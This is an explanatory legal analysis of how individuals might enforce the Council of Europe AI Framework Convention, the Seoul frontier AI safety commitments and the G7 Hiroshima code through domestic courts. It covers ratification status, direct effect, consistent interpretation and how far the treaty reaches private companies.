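# Legal hooks for domestic enforcement in international AI agreements

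## The three instruments and what it takes to enforce one at home

International AI agreements set out how governments and companies should develop, use and control AI systems. One is a Council of Europe treaty. Others are voluntary, chiefly the pledges that AI companies made around a 2024 summit in Seoul and the code of conduct that the G7 governments issued in 2023. None of the three has its own international court, so a person, regulator or civil society group that wants to enforce one generally has to start at home. They need a legal hook, meaning a provision or statement that they can rely on before a domestic court or authority to obtain a legal consequence, such as an order, a fine or compensation.

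### Who made them and whom they address

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its members negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Framework Convention) with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The treaty's full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The organisation's Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and the first signatories signed it in Vilnius on 5 September. It addresses states and the EU, and most of its operative articles open with the words "Each Party shall". It has the full legal status of a treaty, since the Council of Europe's glossary of treaty terms lists framework conventions among its treaties. The word "framework" signals general drafting that later instruments may fill in. The United Nations'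 *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the best-known example, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which added specific duties under a general 1985 convention on the ozone layer.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are promises by companies. The UK and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024. In a UK government press release, South Korea's Minister Lee said global AI companies had established them in collaboration with the two governments. Sixteen organisations agreed at the start, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai in China, and the UK government's page on the commitments (2024) had added others by February 2025. The companies describe the commitments as voluntary in the text (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The central promise is to publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company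 assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models.

The G7 governments wrote the Hiroshima code for organisations that develop advanced AI, which can include universities and public bodies as well as firms. The G7 leaders announced their agreement on 30 October 2023, according to the National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023). The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" and calls on organisations to follow it while governments develop more lasting rules. So no company promised anything when the code was published. A company makes a public statement of its own only when it endorses the code or files a public report on its practices. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has accepted these reports since February 2025 under its voluntary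 *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

The United Nations guide lists four conditions for a treaty. Its makers must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law must govern the instrument, and it must be in writing. The instrument's title matters very little. The Seoul commitments are not a treaty because companies have no power to make one, and by writing "voluntary" the companies also showed that they did not intend to create legal duties. The G7 governments had the power to make a treaty but chose to issue guidance instead.

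Even a treaty usually does not bind a state when its minister signs. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how states make treaties (Foreign and Commonwealth Office print, 1980), sets out the rules. Signature alone can bind a state if the treaty says so, but Article 30 of the Framework Convention requires ratification, the act by which a state gives its definitive consent. ("Acceptance" and "approval" have the same effect.) A state that has signed but not ratified is a signatory. Until it makes clear that it will not join, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires it only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. An individual seems unlikely to win much in a domestic court on that duty alone. Signatories also face no deadline, since a state may ratify at any time after signing, according to a Council of Europe leaflet.

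The Framework Convention can enter into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed. If the last required ratification arrived on 10 March, the three months would end on 10 June and the treaty would enter into force on 1 July. A signatory that ratifies later waits the same period before the treaty binds it. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force is a "contracting State"; it becomes a Party only once the treaty is in force for it. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's, so the treaty had no Parties yet.

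Suppose the treaty is in force and a company in one of the Parties sells a hiring tool that screens out disabled applicants. The company has not broken the treaty, because it has no obligations under it. The state has broken it only if it failed to take the measures it promised the other Parties. If the Parties disagree about that, Article 29 says they must try to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. A rejected applicant benefits from the treaty only if domestic law lets them use it against the state, or if the state has passed a law that the company must obey.

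A company's pledge presents nearly the opposite difficulty. If a company that joined the Seoul commitments never publishes a safety framework, a critic would want to sue the same company that broke its word. But the company made its promise to the world at large, and treaty law does not govern that promise. Whether anyone can take the company to court depends on a particular country's ordinary law, such as contract or consumer protection law.

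### The five parts of a legal hook

*The application of informal international instruments before domestic courts* (Kanetake and Nollkaemper, 2014) distinguishes whether a provision is binding from two questions that people often confuse with it: whether it requires action and whether courts can enforce it. A provision of a binding treaty may only encourage action, and a provision with full legal force in a country may still be unenforceable in its courts. In practice, a legal hook needs five parts, and a claim can fail if any one of them is missing, as these invented cases show.

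1. A definite duty. A by-law obliges a city's housing office to "promote trustworthy AI". A tenant whose application a program rejected can get into court, but cannot name anything that the office had to do and did not do.
2. Someone who owes it. A statute obliges public employers to test recruitment software for bias. A private bank uses the same software untested, and a rejected applicant sues the bank. The duty is perfectly clear, and the bank does not owe it.
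3. Someone entitled to invoke it, which lawyers call standing. A police force must publish a yearly audit of its face recognition system, and under the statute only the national auditor may go to court about it. A civil liberties group notices that the audit never came out. It can write to the auditor.
4. A forum that can hear them. Two countries agree that any traveller may challenge an automated visa refusal before a joint panel, and they close their ordinary courts to such cases. They never get round to appointing the panel.
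5. A remedy. An ombudsman finds that a school broke its duty to have a teacher check exam marks produced by software. The ombudsman can only recommend a fresh marking, and the school declines.

The parts of a legal hook can come from different documents, and often will. A treaty might supply the duty, a general statute on judicial review might supply the standing and the forum, and a civil code might supply the damages. Voluntary texts depend even more on other law, because they can supply little beyond a statement. A company's pledge could work as a legal hook only if national law supplied the missing parts.

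Scholars of international relations use a related scale. *The Concept of Legalization*, by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, grades international arrangements by obligation (whether the rules legally bind), precision (whether they define the conduct required) and delegation (whether third parties have authority over them). This works well for comparing arrangements between states, but someone with a grievance at home needs finer distinctions, because an arrangement can score fairly well on all three and still leave that person without standing or without a remedy.

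### Pressure without a legal entitlement

Much of what people call enforcement involves no legal hook. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, four large developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The magazine then asked the responsible ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments. Such coverage embarrasses companies publicly and adds some political pressure, because the government might legislate if they do not behave. Market pressure comes from buyers, investors and insurers. For example, a hospital group might refuse to license a model from any developer without a published safety framework.

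If a company ignores pressure, any consequence depends on what other people choose to do, and they may lose interest. A legal hook lets a court or authority impose a consequence even after they do. Pressure can act within days and reach conduct that no statute covers, but a person harmed by an AI system has no legal right to demand it. Pressure can also create a legal duty. Once the hospital group writes the safety framework into its purchase contract, it can sue if the company breaches it.

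### Three ways an instrument can matter in law

An international text can serve in a legal case as a source of duty, as an aid to interpreting another law, or as evidence of what a company said or knew. An instrument that is useless for one of these purposes may be quite good for another.

Using a text as a source of duty means arguing that the text itself obliged the defendant to act. Whether a court will consider this argument for a treaty depends first on the country, because each state decides for itself whether international law forms part of its domestic law (Nollkaemper 2018, *General Aspects*). In the Dominican Republic, it does. A land court there divided a dead man's estate under a statute that disadvantaged one son, Gallardo Montilla, because he was born out of wedlock. He relied on two human rights treaties that forbid such discrimination, but the land court dismissed them as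 foreign legislation. In 1997 the Supreme Court quashed the judgment, holding that the country had approved the treaties and the judges therefore had to consider whether they affected the result. A treaty provision has direct effect when a person can rely on it in this way without an implementing law. The Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code are not treaties, so they cannot have direct effect in this sense.

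An international text can more easily serve as an aid to interpretation, because the duty comes from an ordinary domestic law and the judge consults the text only to decide what that law means. In consistent interpretation, judges read domestic law to agree with the country's international obligations where its wording allows. Nollkaemper describes a case from Iceland, where treaties have no domestic force until the legislature enacts them. Prosecutors had charged a ship's captain and its operator with fishing without a quota. The men argued that the quota law violated their constitutional freedom of employment, which the legislature may restrict only if the public interest demands it. In 2000 the Supreme Court upheld the law. It cited Iceland's obligations under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which Iceland had not incorporated, to explain why the public interest demanded catch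 limits. The men's duty came from the fisheries statute, but the court used the treaty to support the case against them, which shows that consistent interpretation does not always favour the person challenging the state.

Judges sometimes go further and consult texts that do not bind their country. Kanetake and Nollkaemper note that courts may refer to treaties their states have not yet ratified, which matters for the Framework Convention. Kanetake (2018), in *Soft Law*, collects cases in which judges drew on non-binding comments by UN human rights committees, with varying results. The Tokyo District Court held in 2001 that such comments were neither authoritative nor binding, while a South African High Court treated them as authoritative in 2002. According to Kanetake, such texts are more persuasive when they have an institutional link to a treaty, when the body behind them resembles a court,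 or when they are widely accepted. The Explanatory Report, the official commentary published with the Framework Convention, has the treaty link, although the Council of Europe states that such reports are not an authoritative interpretation. The Hiroshima code has the backing of at least seven governments. The Seoul commitments look like the weakest candidate, since companies made them and a judge has little reason to let companies decide what a statute means.

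The ranking of the three instruments probably reverses when they are used as evidence. In that role, the text helps to prove a fact rather than creating or explaining a duty. If a developer announces, on joining an international pledge, that outside experts test every model before release, and no such testing takes place, a consumer protection authority does not have to show that the pledge was binding. The duty not to mislead customers comes from the consumer statute, and the announcement proves what the company told them. Pledges can also help to show what a developer knew. A developer that has endorsed a document listing a particular danger will find it awkward to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it.

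This differs from the evidentiary use that Kanetake describes, in which courts cite UN resolutions to prove that a rule of customary international law exists, as an American court did in *Filártiga*. Those resolutions are evidence of what the law is, and it matters that states wrote them. In a case about a misleading announcement, the court needs evidence of what one company said, so a specific promise in the company's own name is stronger evidence than a treaty that never mentions the company.

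## When a court can use the Council of Europe treaty

### Status in December 2026

No court can yet apply the Framework Convention as binding law, because the treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, and in late October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed only one, the EU's of 15 May. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 31 October, the three-month waiting period would have delayed entry into force until 1 February 2027.

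The entry-into-force column in a treaty register shows whether a treaty is in force for each signatory. In October, that column was empty for every signatory to the Council of Europe treaty. Websites sometimes report otherwise. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), Werner wrote that enough signatories had ratified, including the United Kingdom, France and Norway, for the treaty to enter into force that November. But the United Kingdom and Norway have only signed, and France has not signed. The Council of Europe's overview page can also mislead, because it already lists the EU under "Parties".

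More ratifications may be slow to arrive. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked when the UK would ratify. The minister gave no date and replied that the treaty is flexible and creates no new human rights obligations, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Swiss government has decided to ratify but does not plan to consult on a draft implementing act until spring 2027, according to the *Artificial intelligence* page of OFCOM, the Swiss communications office.

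Meanwhile, Article 18 obliges both signatories and states that have ratified not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. For states that have ratified, this duty lapses if entry into force is unduly delayed. A government that runs a badly tested benefits algorithm during this period probably does not breach the duty.

A private claimant has won on this kind of obligation at least once, in *Opel Austria v Council* (1997). In December 1993 the Council of the European Union imposed a customs duty on Opel Austria's gearboxes, days before an agreement that prohibited such duties entered into force. The EU's lower court annulled the measure. It reasoned that the European Community had already approved the agreement, that the date of entry into force was known, and that the relevant provision would have direct effect from that date. The Framework Convention has no known date of entry into force,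 and its direct effect is doubtful.

### The EU's ratification and its 27 member states

The EU ratified the treaty in its own name. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) gives the reason. The treaty largely overlaps with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems, and with other EU legislation, so joining it could affect those common rules. Under EU law, that gives the Union exclusive power to join, and the decision concludes that "only the Union should become a party". The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) had recommended this "EU only" form over a "mixed" agreement, in which the member states join alongside the Union.

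This choice makes the threshold harder to reach. The EU's ratification counts as one of the five, but not towards the three from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. All 27 EU countries are members, and under a mixed agreement any three of them could have met the condition. Now the three must come from the 19 members outside the EU, of which all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have signed. The remaining ratification could come from another of those fifteen signatories or from Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States or Uruguay.

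The ministers left a way for member states to join later. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, and if it cannot get enough, the Commission should propose letting the member states join as well. But the Conference adopts its rules of procedure after the treaty enters into force, so this fallback would probably come too late to help reach the five ratifications needed for that. A Council of Europe leaflet lists "all G7 members" among the signatories, which is true of France, Germany and Italy only if the EU's signature counts as theirs.

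Once the Framework Convention is in force for the EU, French courts must treat it as part of EU law, although France itself will not be a Party. This is because Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides that agreements the Union concludes bind its institutions and its member states. If Norway ratified the convention and then objected to French practice, it would have to take the matter up with the EU rather than France.

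### How a treaty enters domestic law

In the United Kingdom, ministers ratify treaties but only Parliament can change domestic law, so ratification does not change the law by itself. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *R (SC) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2021), in which families challenged a law limiting child tax credit, a welfare payment, to two children. They relied partly on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the UK had ratified but Parliament had not incorporated. Lord Reed held that an unincorporated treaty is not part of UK law, and that the court could not decide whether the government had broken it. The families also lost their claim under the Human Rights Act.

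Even after ratification, a British claimant could not sue under the Framework Convention unless Parliament passed an act giving the treaty domestic force. The government does not seem to be planning such an act. In the same June exchange in Hansard, the minister stressed that states have broad discretion over implementation and may leave it to regulators in each sector.

Dutch courts start from the opposite rule. Under Article 93 of the Dutch Constitution, treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone become binding once the government has published them. Article 94 obliges courts to set aside even an act of parliament that conflicts with such a provision. Parties in Dutch cases therefore usually dispute whether the provision is definite enough for a judge to apply. But the Netherlands will not itself ratify the Framework Convention, so the convention will come before Dutch judges as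 EU law, and the Court of Justice of the European Union will have final authority over whether it has direct effect. Switzerland also accepts treaties into its law without an implementing statute, and Swiss judges may have to decide for themselves whether the convention has direct effect.

The United States Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but American courts enforce only self-executing treaties, which take effect as domestic law without a statute. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), a Mexican man on death row relied on an International Court of Justice ruling that the United States had to reconsider his conviction because the police had not told him he could contact his consulate. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with that court's decisions. The Supreme Court read those words as a commitment by the government to act in future, and refused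 to enforce the ruling. The Council of Europe treaty's duty to adopt or maintain measures looks even more like a promise of future government action. The Senate could also remove any doubt by declaring the treaty non-self-executing when it consents to ratification, as it did with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992.

The EU has its own test, which the Court of Justice set out in *Air Transport Association of America* (C-366/10, 2011). Airlines had challenged the inclusion of flights in the EU's emissions trading scheme, arguing that it breached several international agreements. The Court held that a claimant can use an agreement to attack EU legislation if three conditions hold:

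- The agreement binds the EU.
- Its nature and broad logic allow a court to use it in this way.
- The provision is unconditional and sufficiently precise, which means that it contains a clear obligation that does not depend on any later measure for its implementation or effects.

The airlines could not rely on the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, because it did not bind the EU. The Kyoto Protocol did bind the EU, but the Court found its provision on aircraft emissions too conditional, because it left the parties to pursue reductions through the UN's aviation agency. The airlines could rely on some provisions of the EU's Open Skies agreement with the United States, but they lost on the merits.

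### The argument against direct effect

The treaty's wording, which the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduces in full, gives a government defending a claim in an EU country a fairly strong argument:

1. A person can rely on a treaty provision only if it contains a clear obligation that does not depend on a later measure.
2. Most of the treaty's substantive articles oblige each Party only to "adopt or maintain measures" towards some aim, such as equality or accountability.
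3. Each Party chooses those measures. Article 1(2) allows "legislative, administrative or other measures" and lets Parties vary them with the severity and probability of harm.
4. If a Party has this much choice, a court cannot identify the measure that a claimant should have had, and the claimant's protection depends on what the Party later decides.
5. These articles therefore have no direct effect.

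The first premise is settled EU law, and anyone can check the second against the text. The Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) gives the third a good deal of support. It explains that "adopt or maintain" lets a Party rely on laws it already has, and that circulars, guidance and other measures without legal force may also be enough. Article 1(2) itself allows "other measures", so a claimant would gain little by objecting that the report is not an authoritative interpretation.

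The fourth premise is weaker, because a state can be free to choose its means and still owe a definite result. The Dutch Supreme Court addressed this point in 2014, in a case about the World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty, which is also a framework convention and has very similar wording. The treaty obliges each party to "adopt and implement" effective measures "providing for protection from exposure to tobacco smoke" in indoor public places. The Dutch government had exempted small cafés without staff from its smoking ban, and an association of non-smokers sued. The state argued that the treaty left the choice of measures to governments. The court held that this freedom did not rule out direct effect, because the required result was clear enough for a court to apply, and it found the exemption unlawful.

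The phrase "adopt or maintain measures" does not defeat a claim by itself, but most of the results the Framework Convention requires are vague too. Under Article 8, transparency and oversight requirements must be "adequate" and suited to the particular context and risks, and Article 10 requires measures "with a view to ensuring" respect for equality. A judge can tell whether a café is full of smoke, but the treaty offers almost no help in deciding how much transparency is adequate for, say, a tax authority's fraud model. The word "maintain" adds a practical difficulty, since the claimant may have to show that all of a country's existing laws together fall short. A claimant would do best against a Party that had taken no relevant measures at all.

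Two further points favour the government. In *Z* (C-363/12, 2014), the Court of Justice held that the UN disability convention, which also obliges states to adopt appropriate measures, did not have direct effect, because its obligations depended on later acts by the parties. The Framework Convention's drafting history also suggests that its negotiators did not want to create rights people could invoke directly. Early public drafts gave people affected by AI systems express rights, including a right to human review. The negotiators removed these rights in the July 2023 draft, leaving duties on states.

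### Testing the firmer articles

Two provisions are exceptions to the second premise. Article 15(1), on procedural safeguards, obliges each Party to "ensure" that safeguards are available to people when an AI system significantly affects their human rights. It specifies a result and who should benefit, and it does not mention adopting or maintaining measures. It is therefore probably the treaty's best candidate for direct effect.

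But the safeguards need only be available "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law", and similar wording prevented a treaty provision from having direct effect in the Slovak brown bear case (C-240/09, 2011). The Slovak environment ministry had refused to recognise an environmental association, Lesoochranárske zoskupenie VLK, as a party to official proceedings about exceptions to the legal protection of brown bears. The association relied on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental information and justice, which requires its parties to ensure access to review procedures for members of the public who meet the criteria, "if any", in national law. The Court of Justice held that this provision lacked direct effect because access depended on criteria that national law still had to set.

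A claimant could argue that the two texts differ. The Aarhus provision let national law decide who could bring a challenge, whereas Article 15(1) identifies the beneficiaries as the people affected, and its reference to domestic law arguably concerns only the form of the safeguards. This argument is reasonable, but the court would still have to decide which safeguards the person should have had. They might include a hearing, reasons for the decision or human review, none of which Article 15(1) specifies.

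Article 26(1), on oversight, is more concrete. Each Party must "establish or designate one or more effective mechanisms" to oversee compliance, and a judge could easily tell whether a country had done so. But somebody has to create or choose the body and give it powers, and the EU test excludes provisions that depend on later measures of this kind. Article 26(1) also doesn't give any individual a right to a decision from that body. If national law allowed such a claim, a court might declare that a government had failed to set up a body, but it could hardly act as the regulator itself.

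The Council of the European Union's 2026 decision on the treaty may also count against direct effect. Article 3 requires the EU to implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, which shows that the ministers expected people to rely on EU legislation rather than the treaty itself. In *Portugal v Council* (1999), the Court of Justice held that World Trade Organization rules were not normally grounds for challenging EU legislation, and it noted that the Council had said the same when concluding those agreements. The 2026 decision contains no such statement about courts, so it gives weaker support to a government arguing against direct effect.

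### Consistent interpretation

A provision without direct effect can still change the outcome of a case. In the brown bear case, the treaty did not itself give the association standing, but the Court of Justice held that Slovak judges had to interpret their own procedural rules, as far as possible, so that the association could go to court.

The UN disability convention has helped claimants in the same way. In *HK Danmark* (C-335/11 and C-337/11, 2013), two Danish employees had lost their jobs, with reduced notice, after long absences through illness. An EU directive prohibited discrimination on the ground of disability but did not define disability. The Court had earlier defined it fairly narrowly. After the EU ratified the convention, the Court used the treaty's broader definition and held that a long-term illness could qualify if it hindered a person from taking part fully in working life.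 A year later, in *Z*, the Court held that the convention had no direct effect. A treaty that is too conditional to enforce directly can evidently still be definite enough to settle the meaning of a word in a directive.

The Framework Convention's most promising use in EU courts is as a guide to interpreting EU legislation. Agreements that bind the EU rank above ordinary EU legislation, so judges must read that legislation consistently with them where they can. The argument is easier to make for this treaty because the Council of the EU chose to implement it through the AI Act. Suppose a bank uses a high-risk AI system to refuse someone a loan. Article 86 of the AI Act can entitle that person to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in the decision. If the bank supplied only two general sentences, the applicant could argue that an explanation is meaningful only if it helps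 a person contest the decision, which is one aim of the treaty's chapter on remedies. The bank's duty to explain would come from the AI Act, and the court would use the treaty to help decide how much the bank had to explain.

However, if the AI Act clearly excluded the bank's system from Article 86, a judge could not use the treaty to rewrite the exclusion. EU law also forbids judges to use consistent interpretation to create or increase a person's criminal liability. Until the treaty is in force for the EU, judges may consult it but need not follow it.

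British and American courts have comparable but more limited practices. When a statute is ambiguous, British judges presume that Parliament did not intend to break the country's treaty obligations. Since the *Charming Betsy* case of 1804, American judges have avoided reading a statute in a way that conflicts with international law if another reading is possible. These presumptions would help a claimant only if Parliament or Congress had left the point open, and they are strongest for treaties that already bind the country.

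### The route through the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights cannot hear claims under the Framework Convention, although both belong to the Council of Europe, because the court's jurisdiction covers only the European Convention on Human Rights and its protocols. All 46 member states are parties to the European Convention, which protects rights including privacy, fair trial and freedom of expression. It already applies to governments' use of AI. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court held that the Russian authorities had violated a peaceful protester's rights to privacy and free expression, partly because they had used facial recognition to find and arrest him in the Moscow metro.

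A court could use the Framework Convention in such a case to help decide what those existing rights require. The leading judgment is *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008). A Turkish union of municipal workers had negotiated a collective agreement with a local council, and the Turkish courts held that the union had no power to do so. The European Convention protects the right to form and join trade unions but does not mention collective bargaining. The Strasbourg court consulted international labour conventions and the European Social Charter, including articles of the Charter that Turkey had not accepted. It concluded that the right to bargain collectively had become an essential part of trade union freedom, and that Turkey had violated it.

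The court held that judges can consult treaties the state in the case has not ratified if the relevant instruments show a continuing development in international law, or in the domestic law of most member states, and common ground on the particular issue. A person refused asylum with the help of an undisclosed algorithm could therefore cite the Framework Convention even against a country that never signed it, as long as they had a claim under the European Convention.

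The Framework Convention shows some common ground among 42 of the Council of Europe's 46 members. Fifteen non-EU members have signed it, and the EU's ratification will commit the 27 EU members through EU law. However, only the EU has ratified it. In *Marckx v. Belgium* (1979), a case about children born outside marriage, the court relied on two treaties that only four states each had ratified, but it pointed out that both were in force. The Framework Convention does not meet even that modest standard because it is not yet in force.

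Governments would also quote the Explanatory Report, which states that the treaty does not aim to create new human rights or human rights obligations. This is a good answer to someone who claims a new, free-standing right to human review, but a weaker one to someone relying on the right to privacy or a fair trial, because the same paragraph explains that the treaty ensures states apply their existing human rights obligations to AI. The claimant could accept that the right already exists and argue that the treaty helps show what that right requires when a computer makes the decision.

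This route is slow. The claimant must normally exhaust the remedies in their own country, then apply to Strasbourg within four months of the final domestic decision. They can sue only a state, so someone with a complaint about a company must argue that the state failed to protect them. But a judgment binds the state, and the court can order compensation. The judgment can also influence later domestic cases. British courts, for example, must take Strasbourg judgments into account under the Human Rights Act, so they could have to consider an interpretation that began with the Framework Convention even though Parliament had never incorporated the treaty.

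### Court citations so far

As of December 2026, no court appeared to have relied on the Framework Convention in a judgment, nor any Advocate General in an opinion, which is unsurprising for such a recent treaty. Advocates General are independent advisers who propose solutions to the Court of Justice before it rules.

Courts may well cite the treaty before it enters into force, and some citations will matter very little. Strasbourg judgments usually list relevant international texts in a separate part before the reasoning, and a treaty can appear there without affecting the result. A citation carries more weight if the judges use the treaty to choose between two readings of a right or statute, as the Court of Justice did with the disability convention in *HK Danmark*. An Advocate General's use of the treaty would be persuasive at most, because the Court of Justice can reject the opinion or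 reach the same result without mentioning the treaty.

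## Which public bodies and companies the treaty reaches

All of these arguments assume that the Framework Convention covers the AI system in the case, which depends on Article 3. That article covers activities at any stage of an AI system's life, from design to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each Party must apply the treaty to such activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, a Party need only "address risks and impacts", and it has a wide choice of how to do so.

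### Public authorities and their contractors

According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the term "public authority" includes public bodies at every level, from a municipality to a supranational organisation, and any private person who exercises official powers. Companies act on a public authority's behalf when they provide public services, for example under a government contract. If a city pays a company to rank housing applicants with an AI system, the Party must apply the treaty to that ranking as if the city's own staff had produced it.

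Courts may still disagree about who acts for the state. Under general international law, a private firm's conduct usually counts as the state's if the law gives the firm governmental authority, or if the state instructs, directs or controls it. The Explanatory Report refers to private provision of public services, which seems wider and might include a private clinic that treats publicly funded patients.

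British judges took a narrow view of a similar question in *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007). The council had placed an 84-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease in a private care home under a contract with the company that ran it. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held by three to two that the company was not performing a public function, so she could not rely on the Human Rights Act against it. Parliament later reversed the result for care homes. A claimant in a comparable dispute over an AI contractor could point out that the Explanatory Report expressly mentions contracts with public authorities, but British judges would be interpreting the wording of whatever implementing act Parliament had passed.

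How the treaty applies to ready-made software is less clear. It plainly covers a tax office's use of a commercial fraud detector, but if the company built the software for the whole market, it probably did not develop it on the tax office's behalf. The Explanatory Report includes public procurement in the treaty's scope, so a claimant would do better to challenge the tax office's decision to buy and use the software than the company's decision to build it.

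### The choice for other companies

A Party can meet its duty towards the rest of the private sector either by applying Chapters II to VI of the treaty to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". Those chapters contain nearly all of the treaty's substantive rules, including those on equality, transparency, remedies and risk management. The Party must state its choice in a private-sector declaration when it signs or ratifies.

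According to the Explanatory Report, a Party must at least do more than acknowledge the risks, but it does not necessarily have to legislate and may use voluntary measures. A government could therefore encourage its banks to sign a code of conduct on automated lending. If a bank ignored the code and refused someone a loan, the treaty would give that person no legal hook against the bank, and probably none against the government either, unless the code was so weak that it did not address the risk at all.

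The duties in Chapters II to VI are loosely worded, so a government that applies them also has a good deal of freedom. In practice, the difference is that it has to cover the subjects in those chapters. For instance, it would need to make some remedy available to people harmed by companies' AI systems, whereas a government relying on other measures could argue that guidance and industry standards are enough.

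A Party may amend its declaration at any time. According to the Explanatory Report, the drafters expected governments that choose other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolves. But Article 3 does not prevent a Party from withdrawing a promise to apply the chapters to companies.

### What governments have declared or planned

The EU and Ukraine have made opposite choices. In its declaration of 15 May 2026, reproduced in the Dutch government's treaty database, the EU undertakes to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors through the AI Act, and adds that other EU law may contribute. When Ukraine signed in May 2025, it declared that it would take other appropriate measures but did not name any.

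The EU's declaration helps the loan applicant in the previous section, who used the treaty to argue for a fuller explanation from the bank under the AI Act. Without the declaration, the bank could have replied that the treaty's chapter on remedies need not apply to private lenders. The applicant can now answer that the EU has undertaken to apply that chapter to companies through the AI Act.

However, the AI Act does not match the treaty exactly. Most of its requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, a category the treaty does not use. Even in a sensitive field such as recruitment, a system can fall outside that class if it performs only a narrow procedural task. The declaration also refers to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, which omits development, though the treaty covers it. A claimant whose complaint falls into one of these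 gaps would have to rely on other EU legislation, such as data protection law.

Switzerland signed without a declaration, as did Albania, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Liechtenstein, North Macedonia and Uruguay. Each can still make one when it ratifies. The Swiss government considered both a minimal implementation of the treaty, with stronger obligations on the state than on private actors, and a more comprehensive one, according to the law firm CMS's *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*. It has since decided to keep legislation as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in key areas for fundamental rights, such as data protection. The draft act will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, according to OFCOM, which also expects non-binding measures.

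Some of those measures could come from industry. In February 2026 the government's digital advisory board discussed implementing the treaty through codes of ethics, standards and voluntary commitments by individual industries, according to the press release *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). A Swiss applicant who wants to sue a private employer over a hiring algorithm will therefore need to know which parts of the plan the act includes.

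The UK seems likely to rely on other measures as well, since the minister's emphasis on sector regulators fits that choice better than a promise to apply five chapters to every company. Norway may end up closer to the EU. Much EU legislation applies to it through its membership of the European Economic Area, and in June 2025 its government consulted on a bill to apply the AI Act in Norway. If such a law takes effect, Norway could make a declaration much like the EU's.

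### How the private-sector clause changed

The earliest public drafts, from 2022 and early 2023, covered both public and private actors and defined "AI provider" and "AI user". The negotiating committee's chair removed both features in July 2023. The resulting draft, the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)*, still did not distinguish between the two sectors and applied to any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

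By the December 2023 draft, the negotiators had three competing proposals for the scope:

- Option A kept a single rule for everyone.
- Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them, and asked each Party to take "appropriate steps" on private entities.
- Option C began with a single rule but put the difference into a later chapter. Parties would take all appropriate measures for public authorities, including legislation, while for private entities they would "take steps to address progressively risks and impacts".

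The final 2024 text combines Option B's division with much of Option C's wording. The negotiators dropped "progressively", which would have given a government an easy excuse for having done little so far. They also added the declaration and a sentence forbidding a Party to derogate from or limit its international human rights obligations when it deals with private actors.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group, criticised the compromise in *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. It warned of a significant loophole and reported that the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". The criticism is persuasive because companies build most AI systems and use many of them to decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat. A government can ratify the treaty, choose voluntary measures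 and leave those companies' legal duties unchanged.

Defenders of the compromise can argue that a stricter treaty would have attracted fewer countries. Some of the eleven non-member states in the negotiations were unlikely to accept binding rules for their companies. The committee kept national positions confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which governments would have rejected a stricter treaty. So far, five of the eleven have signed the treaty and none has ratified it.

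The ban on derogation is a better reply in Europe than elsewhere, because the European Convention on Human Rights sometimes requires states to protect people from private companies. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private employer had read an engineer's online messages and dismissed him for using the company's internet connection for personal purposes. The European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had violated his right to privacy, because its courts had not properly weighed his interests against the employer's. If an employer used AI to read the messages, Romania could not use its flexibility under Article 3 to avoid its duty to protect the employee. But the ban only preserves obligations that a state already has, so it adds least in countries such as the United States, which is outside the European Convention and whose courts do not directly enforce the main UN human rights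 treaty it has joined.

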